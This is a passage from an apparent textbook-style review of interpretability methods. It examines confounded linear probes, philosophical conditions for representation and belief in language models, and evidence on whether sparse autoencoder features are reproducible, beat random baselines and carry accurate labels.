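Sometimes the confounding property and the target cannot be separated in the data. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave 750 problems to the model Qwen3-14B. The problems were of three types: deductive, inductive and abductive (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type with 100% accuracy. However, each type came from its own benchmark, with its own vocabulary and layout, so the 250 deductive problems were exactly the 250 problems from one benchmark.

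Sahoo and colleagues removed the part of the activations that a linear model could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they concluded that the probe had detected only format.

The experiment does not support that conclusion. Because benchmark and reasoning type are the same label here, removing one removes the other, and accuracy would have dropped to chance even if the network represented deduction perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues partly concede this, writing that the procedure may remove genuine signal. They also pushed the activations from one type towards another, which corrected 40.0% of the wrong answers they tried it on, while pushes in random directions corrected 31.7%. With at most 15 problems, that difference could easily be chance, and they could easily have missed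 a real effect.

The study does establish that the original 100% score was no evidence about reasoning. Testing whether the network distinguishes types of reasoning would require problems of all three types written in the same format, just as testing the French and formality probes required French chat messages and English legislation.

### Harding's three conditions

Even a probe with no confounders could extract accurate information that the network never uses. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a nephew whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The nephew forecasts prices accurately by reversing the uncle's predictions. His forecasts rely entirely on what the uncle tells him, but the uncle believes the opposite and invests accordingly.

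In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding took three widely accepted conditions on representation from the philosophy of cognitive science and turned each into an experiment. According to Harding, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

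**Information.** A successful probe is enough to meet this condition. The information that activations h carry about a label Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty left once the activations are known. A probe's expected loss on new examples is never below H(Z | h), so it puts a floor under the information. If half the statements are true, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about truth.

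To test whether the network uses information about a property, the researcher changes the activations so that every plausible probe for that property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers as before. Harding calls this an "ablate" intervention. If the network uses the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. Ablating grammatical number should bring both closer to 50%. If the model switched to "was" instead, the intervention would have changed something other than number.

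**Misrepresentation.** This test starts from a mistake the model makes. Suppose a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because some internal state marks "waltzes" as a verb. A "correct" intervention pushes that state towards "noun". If the model then rates the sentence as more grammatical, the state was misrepresenting the word. A state that carried no information about parts of speech could not misrepresent them in this sense, and correcting it would have no effect.

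No one can run these experiments in full, because there are endless possible probes and endless other properties to hold constant. Harding treats them as ideals and suggests training several probes for each property and comparing each intervention with random interventions of the same size. Some properties may be so closely correlated in the training data that no intervention can change one without the other.

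Harding's conditions for representation are also disputed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts an almost identical information condition and a closely related use condition, but omits misrepresentation. Harding includes it because misrepresentation should explain a system's failures as representation explains its successes. The 2025 paper argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own, so a test for representation need not include the possibility of error. According to *Use and usability* (2026), whether a state can be mistaken may also depend on which decoder one assumes. If information counts as usable only when a linear decoder can read it, the best linear decoder will make errors that might count as misrepresentations, even where a more complicated decoder would make none.

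### What the probe reads and what changes the answer

Tiwari and colleagues tested in more detail whether a model uses what a probe detects. They showed Gemma-2-9B factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False". They then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents to decompose the activations at layer 20, and ranked the latents in two ways. First, they ranked them by how closely each latent's direction d aligned with the TTPD probe's direction w, measured by the size of w·d. Second, they used gradients to estimate how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to small changes in each latent, and ranked the latents by that sensitivity.

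Only 22 of the probe's top 200 latents were also in the top 200 on the other list, though that is nine times the number expected by chance. Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted the contribution of 16 latents at a time from the activations. They counted how many answers changed and measured how far the probe's reading moved.

| Latents removed (16 in each case) | Answers changed | Shift in probe's reading |
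|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and strength of activation | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The latents most aligned with the probe shifted its output three times as much as the latents that ranked high on both lists, but changed half as many answers. Alignment with a probe is therefore a poor guide to which latents affect behaviour.

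The title *Decodability is Not Causality* suggests a sharper split between the two than the table does. The 16 latents in the top row, which Tiwari and colleagues selected for how much they contributed to the probe's reading, changed both the reading and the model's answers the most. Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of answers. The probe had found something that affects the output, but it would be a mistake to pick out its important latents by angle alone, without checking how active they are. The result comes from one model, one layer and one sparse autoencoder, and another autoencoder might divide the direction differently.

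Harding also requires the output to change in a fitting way, and it is unclear whether it did here. In one run, the model initially answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements. Removing the latents that were high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues take this as a sign that the latents supply evidence of truth, but the latents could instead carry a general lean towards the word "True", whatever the statement. Asking the model to reply A for false and B for true would help to distinguish these explanations.

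### Standards for belief

Harding's conditions apply to any property. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what more a representation needs to count as a belief. They propose four standards, each a matter of degree.

Accuracy requires mostly correct answers on facts the model should know, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. This criterion corresponds to Harding's information condition. Coherence requires consistent answers across negations, combinations and paraphrases, so that "the cup is to the right of the dog" gets the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Uniformity requires the same method of reading the network to work across topics such as cities, numbers and job applicants. Use requires the model to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. For instance, if researchers push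 the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella in the rain.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that none of their four criteria (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) is enough alone. Azaria and Mitchell's probe was accurate but failed on negated statements, and the method of Burns and colleagues enforced a form of coherence but detected the word "not" instead of truth. Use is harder to check for beliefs than for grammar. A plural subject calls for "are", but an honest model and a deceptive one use the same true belief differently, so researchers need some idea of what the model is trying to do before they can predict the effect of changing a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein don't make the capacity to misrepresent a separate criterion, because anything that represents truth can assign a statement the wrong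 truth value.

### Discovering what representation is, or deciding

Adding conditions can look like discovering what representation already required. People who hear about the uncle tend to agree that accurate forecasts were never enough to reveal his beliefs, just as hours without food were never the same as hunger. On this view, people already had a concept of representation, tied to explaining why a system succeeds or fails, and each new condition makes part of that concept explicit. A proposed condition can then be wrong, and the dispute over misrepresentation is about a fact.

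The standard for saying that a network represents something can also look like a choice researchers make. Harding describes the conditions for representation as building blocks, not a strict definition, and says that how much evidence to demand depends on what one wants to explain. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, since a model could track truth differently for every subject and would simply be hard for people to read. They also admit that requiring reasonable beliefs might be philosophically better than requiring accurate ones, but accuracy is easier to test. Von Klinski and colleagues had to decide whose beliefs count when a model plays a flat-earther. They chose the "default belief", which is what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, because users see the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for producing it. A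 probe that follows the flat-earther's beliefs therefore fails their test, though it would pass one that counted the character's beliefs.

The philosopher Andrew Richmond doubts that scientists need a definition of representation. In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, he argues that talk of representation lets scientists use the structure of something familiar as a model of an unfamiliar mechanism. For example, researchers worked out the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for astronomical calculation, by treating its parts as standing for the sun, the moon and their motions. This helped them understand the gears whether or not the gears represent the moon in a philosopher's sense. Richmond's approach would suit much exploratory work on networks, but it is less help to someone who wants to know if a model is lying, because they need to know which states count as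 the model's beliefs.

The two answers are compatible up to a point. Researchers choose the conditions, but not whether anything in a network meets them, or whether a direction that meets two of them also meets the rest. If the conditions usually went together, that would suggest a real kind of state behind them, much as agreement between different kinds of thermometer did for temperature. For truth, probes have often met some conditions and failed others. Some have been accurate without being coherent, and directions that work on one task have failed on another. The probe that passed all of von Klinski and colleagues' tests is some evidence that the conditions do go together, though they tested whether it could read truth and not whether the models use what it reads.

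## Sparse autoencoders: whether dictionaries agree and beat chance

Researchers can score a probe against labelled examples, but they have no list of a network's true features to check a sparse autoencoder (SAE) against. They can still check SAEs indirectly, either by training several in the same way and seeing whether their dictionaries agree, as Regnault compared thermometers, or by testing how an SAE scores when there is nothing for it to find.

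### What training rewards

The encoder of an SAE turns an activation vector x into a list of latent strengths z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximate copy of x:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are tables of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and σ is a function that sets most of the strengths to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one latent. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make this quantity as small as possible, on average over many activations:

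‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation vector and its copy. S(z) is a penalty for using latents, often the sum of their strengths, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Researchers fix the length of every latent's direction at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the copy, by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a limit. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the k largest strengths for each input.

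The case for this objective rests on the superposition hypothesis, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write as

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

where each v is the direction of a feature, m is much larger than the number of dimensions, and most of the amounts a are zero for any given input. If activations are built this way, a dictionary of the true directions can reconstruct them from a few latents at a time. SAE users rely on the reverse inference, that a dictionary which reconstructs activations from a few latents has found the true directions. This doesn't follow, and the true directions appear nowhere in the training objective.

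The red cube from the invented network of eggs and cubes shows how the inference can fail. Its activations are (1, 1), one unit of colour and one of shape. A "red" latent and a "cube" latent, each with strength 1, reconstruct it perfectly at a penalty of 2λ. A single "red cube" latent, pointing halfway between the two, does the same with a strength of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. If the dictionary has enough latents, training will favour the combined latent even when the network computes colour and shape separately.

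### Same data, different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. They differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights.

Latents come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair them up. They compared latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then used a standard algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once for the encoder's weights and once for the decoder's. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is generous, since it allows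 an angle of about 45 degrees, but random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost never that close.

Two SAEs that differed only in their seed shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B, it was 30%. By comparison, Regnault rejected mercury thermometers above 100 degrees when two of them read 6.5 degrees apart at 350. His air thermometers never differed by more than 0.29 degrees.

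A latent without a partner may still be correct, since "red" and "red egg" can both be correct, but it suggests that the other SAE missed something. In one run, Paulo and Belrose found a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted where it was active with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words.

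One reply is that each dictionary samples from a single larger set of features, and different runs find different parts of it. Results from more seeds partly support this. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, the share of latents found in only one of them fell to about 35%. But the decline was slowing, and the best-fitting formula levels off above zero, which suggests that some latents would never recur no matter how many SAEs one trained.

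Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and counted how often each latent from one run reappeared in the others. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The remaining roughly 38% fell between those cut-offs, with relatively few near the middle of the range. If every SAE drew its latents at random from one larger pool, most latents would recur at similar rates. They did not, so the sampling reply needs amending. A core of latents seems to appear in nearly every run, while the rest vary from run to run.

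The unstable latents also mattered less. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions tended to be about spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor". Removing unstable latents did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to adjust for the difference in frequency.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents are different ways of dividing up the same region of activation space. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the first eighty almost perfectly on every seed, but latents for the other twenty recurred only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe points in a plane about equally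 well, so SAEs trained with different seeds find the same plane but usually divide it into different latents.

In GPT-2, too, the space spanned by the unstable latents of one run closely matched that of another. But this space had an effective dimension of more than 450, around 60% of the whole, so even unrelated spaces of that size would overlap considerably. Gerasimov and colleagues present the plane as one possible mechanism for instability and acknowledge that it may not explain every case.

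### Larger dictionaries and the Einstein latent

Some researchers had hoped that a big enough SAE would find a unique and complete set of features that can't be broken down further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call these features canonical units in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They used SAEs of different sizes, mostly on GPT-2, to test whether the features are complete and whether they can be broken down further.

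One test of completeness inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent had added information that the smaller SAE lacked, and if it got worse, the latent had duplicated information already there. Latents without a close counterpart in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. An SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 of these when compared with an SAE with 768. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and on those inputs the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rose by 0.59, twice the rise in the larger SAE's error.

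Other latents in the larger SAE resembled several latents in the smaller one, as "red cube" resembles both "red" and "cube". To break such latents down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the directions of the 49,152 latents in a large SAE instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

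The decomposition shows that the Einstein latent shares structure with other latents, but it is weaker evidence about which units the network uses. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so much of what is specific to Einstein may lie in the other 45%. A meta-SAE is also an SAE, with its own seed, size and sparsity constraint, and another one might divide the Einstein latent differently. The network could also treat Einstein as a single unit when it produces his birthplace, even though his direction overlaps with the one for scientists. Interventions on GPT-2 itself would be better evidence of which units it uses.

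Both Leask and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE can be useful without being unique. On this view, a researcher should choose the dictionary size that suits the task. This is a good answer to the disagreements over seed and size if the researcher only wants a convenient description. Paulo and Belrose also mention a more ambitious use, listing every feature in a model to verify, for instance, that it will never lie. This view gives up that use, because a list that changes with the seed can't support a claim about everything a model contains.

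### Ways to raise agreement

How much dictionaries agree depends heavily on the SAE's design. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same layer of GPT-2. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| Design | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Latents in at least 95% of other runs | Latents in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
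| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The first design is the oldest and simplest. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work under several limits on the number of active latents, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. In this comparison, every gain in agreement came with some loss of accuracy. Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs with a penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, so the field's move to TopK and its relatives improved reconstruction but made latents less repeatable.

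Gerasimov and colleagues avoided the trade-off by training several SAEs and combining them. They pooled the latents from all the runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary on about 2 million tokens. It had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary TopK SAE and reconstructed activations almost as well. On standard benchmarks, it was slightly better at isolating known concepts in single latents (0.673 against 0.656) and slightly worse on two tests of interventions (0.258 against 0.269, and 0.090 against 0.107).

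Choosing latents because they recur will raise recurrence, so the increase alone doesn't show that the latents are accurate. The result is still interesting because reconstruction hardly worsened, which means the discarded latents were mostly dispensable, though not entirely, since some of the selected latents drifted towards less repeatable directions during the final training.

SAEs also agree more when they are trained on more data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference much earlier, so someone who checked only reconstruction could stop training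 while most of the latents were still changing.

Ghosh and colleagues also proved that SAEs trained on a sample and on the full data converge on the same latents as the data grow. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible solution and that there is only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents. The results with different seeds give reason to doubt both assumptions. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the unstable share was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens and had almost stopped falling.

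### Networks that have learned nothing

Even if dictionaries agreed perfectly, their latents might not reflect anything the network learned. *Case Study*, an online scorecard that rates SAE features on several kinds of validity, says the features may be properties of the dictionary rather than the model. A chance baseline addresses this concern more directly than agreement between dictionaries does.

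The best-known precedent is a test of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a classifier's learned weights with random ones and drew the maps again. Some methods produced much the same map as before, so their maps could not have been explaining what the classifier had learned.

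Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They randomised the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in several ways, such as by drawing new weights with the same average and spread as the originals. They then trained SAEs on both the randomised and the trained models. A language model described 100 latents per SAE and used each description to judge whether marked words in new passages activated the latent.

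On the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. A control, the trained network with fresh random noise in place of each word's input vector, stayed near the 0.5 expected from guessing. The test separated trained from random networks on the smallest models, where the random networks scored relatively low. It failed to separate them on the larger models, which are closer to the ones people most want to understand.

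Defenders of SAEs can reply that a random network still carries structure from its input. Every occurrence of "Stark" enters the network as the same vector, and random weights scramble that vector in the same way each time. In the notation of superposition, if a layer multiplies x by a table of weights W, then

Wx = a₁(Wv₁) + a₂(Wv₂) + … + aₘ(Wvₘ)

The directions change, but the amounts a do not, so the sparsity stays the same. This formula leaves out some of what a real layer does, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that random layers with a nonlinear step kept the sparse structure and might even sharpen it. The noise control removed the structure by giving "Stark" a different vector each time it appeared.

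This reply accounts well for Heap and colleagues' results. In one random network, a latent was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", in the name of a lighting company and in "Tony Stark". The network did have a direction for that piece of text, and the SAE found it. But if the reply is correct, a high score on a trained network may also reflect the text rather than anything the network learned from it.

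Other measurements did separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each latent responded to. The number grew in later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed experiment on a random GPT-2 and found that the share of latents that were stable across seeds collapsed, although the descriptions of its latents could still score well. Agreement between seeds therefore seems to reflect something that training adds, at least in GPT-2.

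### Recovering known features

Nobody has a list of the true features in a real model, but researchers can also test SAEs on artificial data whose features they know. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE on this data and gave each the correct number of latents and of active latents.

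When all the features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, applies its limit across a batch of inputs instead of to each one, and it found 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK found 99.9%, which shows that the features were recoverable, but good reconstruction was a poor indicator of which SAEs had recovered them.

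They then made some features far more common than others, as seems to be true in language. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. The rarest features occurred about three times in a million samples, so it isn't surprising that SAEs missed them. But rarity can't explain the failures in the first experiment.

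In these data, features occur independently of one another, unlike most concepts in text. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger artificial test in which features are correlated and some are special cases of others. There too, SAEs could reconstruct their inputs well without learning the true features. One design with a more elaborate encoder improved its reconstructions by exploiting the interference between overlapping features.

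Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this test. With 20 active latents, the designs ranked in the same order on reconstruction and on how closely they matched the true features. TopK was best on both (0.90 for reconstruction and an average cosine similarity of 0.64 to the true features), and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, was worst (0.77 and 0.31). Reconstruction may therefore be of some use for ranking SAEs, even though a high value does not show that an SAE has found the true features.

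All these tests assume the superposition hypothesis, because their artificial activations are sums of a few fixed directions. An SAE that fails them has failed under the conditions it was designed for, but an SAE could pass and still fail on a real network, where the hypothesis may be wrong.

### Random dictionaries

For real networks, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised the dictionary. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a layer of Gemma-2-2B, along with three restricted versions. The first had a frozen decoder, so its latents kept random directions while the encoder learned when to activate them. The second had a frozen encoder, so random weights largely determined when each latent was active. The third, called "soft-frozen", required each latent's direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

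The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents. The probing test uses the single latent that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing test measures whether swapping latents can change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing other facts about Paris.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Editing facts |
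|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines match fully trained SAEs holds only if one picks the best baseline for each test. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but does much worse on reconstruction and editing. Across two models and several layers, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 on probing and 20 on editing.

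The soft-frozen version comes closest overall, and also scored 0.88 against 0.90 on automatic descriptions, but it is not really random. A latent that starts out perpendicular to a feature can turn towards it until their cosine similarity is 0.6, which may be enough to make it useful. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any particular feature lying within reach of one of the latents is below 1 in 10³¹⁵, which rules out an exact match but not this partial one. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3, explained variance fell to 0.691 and the editing score to 0.681. The baseline had evidently been learning something, though the editing score stayed surprisingly high when that learning was restricted.

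The defences that worked against earlier findings help less here. The network in this experiment was trained, so the defence that random networks retain some structure doesn't apply. On some of these tests, a mostly random dictionary is nearly as useful as a fully trained one, so it isn't enough to say that a dictionary can be useful without being unique. The natural response is to report how far an SAE beats such baselines on each test, as Korznikov and colleagues recommend. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds a comparison at the other extreme, an artificial SAE with the true features built in.

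Random dictionaries would fail a test of agreement between seeds. Two frozen decoders with different seeds contain different random directions, which would almost never reach a similarity of 0.7 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations. Fully trained SAEs have shared from 30% to well over half of their latents, depending on the model, the design and the matching method. Recurrence across seeds is therefore better evidence than any score in the table that a latent reflects something in the network. A recurring latent may still represent a combination such as "red cube", because every SAE is trained to keep few latents active.

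## Labels and scores for single features

A latent that recurs in every sparse autoencoder (SAE) still needs an interpretation. SAEs have too many latents for people to interpret by hand, so researchers have language models write and check the labels.

### How a latent gets the label "coffee"

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* examines latent 9463 at layer 18 of Meta's model Llama 3.1 8B, which has the label "mentions of coffee and related terms". Labels like this usually come from four steps:

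1. Researchers run a large body of text through the network and save the passages on which the latent is most active.
2. A language model reads these passages and writes a short description of what they share.
3. A second model, the judge, gets the description and a mixture of new passages, and predicts which ones activate the latent.
4. The description's score is how well these predictions match the latent's real activity.

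SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, does this for 1,000 randomly chosen latents and averages the scores.

The coffee latent did well in simple checks. It was active on "coffee" and "espresso", and on coffee terms in German and Japanese. When the researchers amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. But it was not active on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema" in a passage about a barista at work.

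### Precision and recall

The label "coffee" implies that the text is about coffee whenever the latent is active, and also that the latent is active whenever the text is about coffee. Precision measures how often the first is true, and recall how often the second is. In this invented example, 200 of 10,000 passages are about coffee:

| | About coffee | Not about coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 48 | 2 |
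| Latent inactive | 152 | 9,798 |

Precision is 48 out of 50, or 96%. Recall is 48 out of 200, or 24%.

The usual score would barely reflect the low recall. Suppose the judge sees 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 random ones that do not, and predicts "active" for every passage about coffee. It gets 48 of the active passages right. About 1.5% of inactive passages are about coffee, so a random 50 will usually contain one or none, and the judge gets about 49 of the 50 right. The description scores 97% even though the latent does not activate on three-quarters of the coffee passages.

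Harder inactive passages make the test more informative. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used inactive passages that activated a different latent with a similar direction. For random latents in eight models, the average AUROC was 0.72 to 0.83 with random inactive passages and 0.64 to 0.71 with the harder ones (0.5 is guessing). *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) proposes subtracting the score of an uninformative prediction (about 50% in the coffee example) and testing whether a description can be used to correctly rank passages with low, medium and high activation.

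Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured something close to recall without using a description. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a latent and had it write ten similar ones. They defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of the new passages that activated it. In an SAE with about a million latents on Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the latents they tested had description scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less.

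The new passages might have been poor imitations, so people compared them with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples. The failures therefore seem real, but they affected only about 6% of the well-described latents. The true share could be higher, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that needed a long context, which together made up 79% of the latents in SAEs of this size.

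Absorption is one known cause of low recall. If an SAE has latents for "maths" and "algebra", it can activate one fewer latent by leaving "maths" inactive on algebra problems. A researcher who uses the "maths" latent to find every passage about mathematics would then miss the algebra problems.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found another cause of low sensitivity in TopK SAEs. They paraphrased texts and checked which latents stayed active. For latents active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k, the limit on active latents, rose from 32 to 128, although reconstruction improved. With a larger k, the weakest latents kept are nearly tied with the strongest ones dropped, so a small change of wording can swap them. A training method that penalised such swaps raised sensitivity by 8.83 percentage points. Some latents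 that become inactive may be working correctly, since a latent for a particular word should become inactive when a paraphrase removes that word.

These results are hard to combine with the earlier ones. Huang and colleagues found that dictionary size made little difference, whereas Tian and colleagues found lower average sensitivity in larger dictionaries (0.85 to 0.87 with a million latents, against 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000). Tian and colleagues also found slightly *higher* sensitivity when more latents were active at once. Both groups could be right, because they used different SAE designs and tests, and studied latents that activate at different frequencies. But a rule from one kind of SAE may not apply to another.

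### Labels that do not fit

Other latents in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* had worse labels than number 9463. One labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was active after "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone. Another, with climate change in its label, was active on more than 96% of tokens.

Layer 18 also had five coffee latents, with labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". The researchers chose ten terms to suit each label and measured how strongly the terms activated all five latents. If the labels captured the differences between the latents, each set of terms should have activated its own latent most. This happened for two of the five sets, compared with one expected by chance.

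The researchers looked for such cases rather than sampling latents at random, so the examples prove that badly wrong labels exist but not how common they are. They argue that a few easily found failures are already a concern for anyone who wants to rely on SAEs for safety.

### Five criteria for "monosemantic"

A latent with one meaning is called monosemantic, and one with several meanings is called polysemantic. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a polysemantic neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. SAEs were supposed to replace such neurons with monosemantic units.

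*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, finds five criteria for monosemanticity in current research. The coffee latent with 24% recall can illustrate how a latent might meet some of these criteria and fail others. Suppose that removing it makes the model use fewer coffee words and write less like a café review. Suppose also that researchers can split its direction into two parts, one that affects only the vocabulary and one that affects only the style.

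| Criterion | The invented coffee latent |
|---|---|
| It is active on a coherent set of inputs | Passes: 48 of its 50 passages are about coffee |
| It reliably detects a particular concept | Fails: it misses 152 of 200 coffee passages |
| It has a short description | Passes: "coffee" scores 97% on the usual test |
| It plays a single causal role | Fails: it controls vocabulary and style |
| It cannot be split into smaller components | Fails: each part has its own effect |

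The paper argues that only two criteria are part of what makes a unit monosemantic. The unit must correspond to a single variable that has a causal role in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria are either inconclusive evidence of monosemanticity or properties that make a unit easier for people to understand. By this standard, the invented latent is not monosemantic, despite its excellent label.

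The latent in the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* may be the reverse case. It is labeled "references to coffee", but it responds to the letters "coff", so it is also active on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote words like "casket" instead of "coffin". They count this against SAEs because they wanted latents for human concepts, not strings of letters. That is fair if the goal is a list of human concepts. But the latent's inputs and effect are both consistent with helping the model write "coff", so the label may be the only thing wrong.

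The constitutive criteria are hard to apply because, to check that a latent corresponds to one variable, a researcher must already know something about which variables the model computes, which the SAE was supposed to reveal. The result also depends on the level of detail. In the network of eggs and cubes, a "red cube" latent is monosemantic if the explanation is about kinds of object, but not if it is about colours and shapes, because splitting the latent into "red" and "cube" would then improve the explanation. Researchers who report that a latent is monosemantic therefore need to say at what level of detail.

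Papers can also use different criteria for "monosemanticity". *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) defines a monosemantic unit as one whose activation reliably corresponds to a specific pattern of meaning. It reports a rank correlation of 0.71 between monosemanticity and its measure of stability, across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE. This correlation is evidence about what activates stable units, not about whether they have a single causal role.

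### What the description score leaves out

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* describes the effect of shuffling an SAE's decoder so that each latent kept its activity but got another latent's direction. The average description score stayed at 0.790, while the score for editing facts fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A high description score is therefore no evidence that a latent's direction is related to its label.

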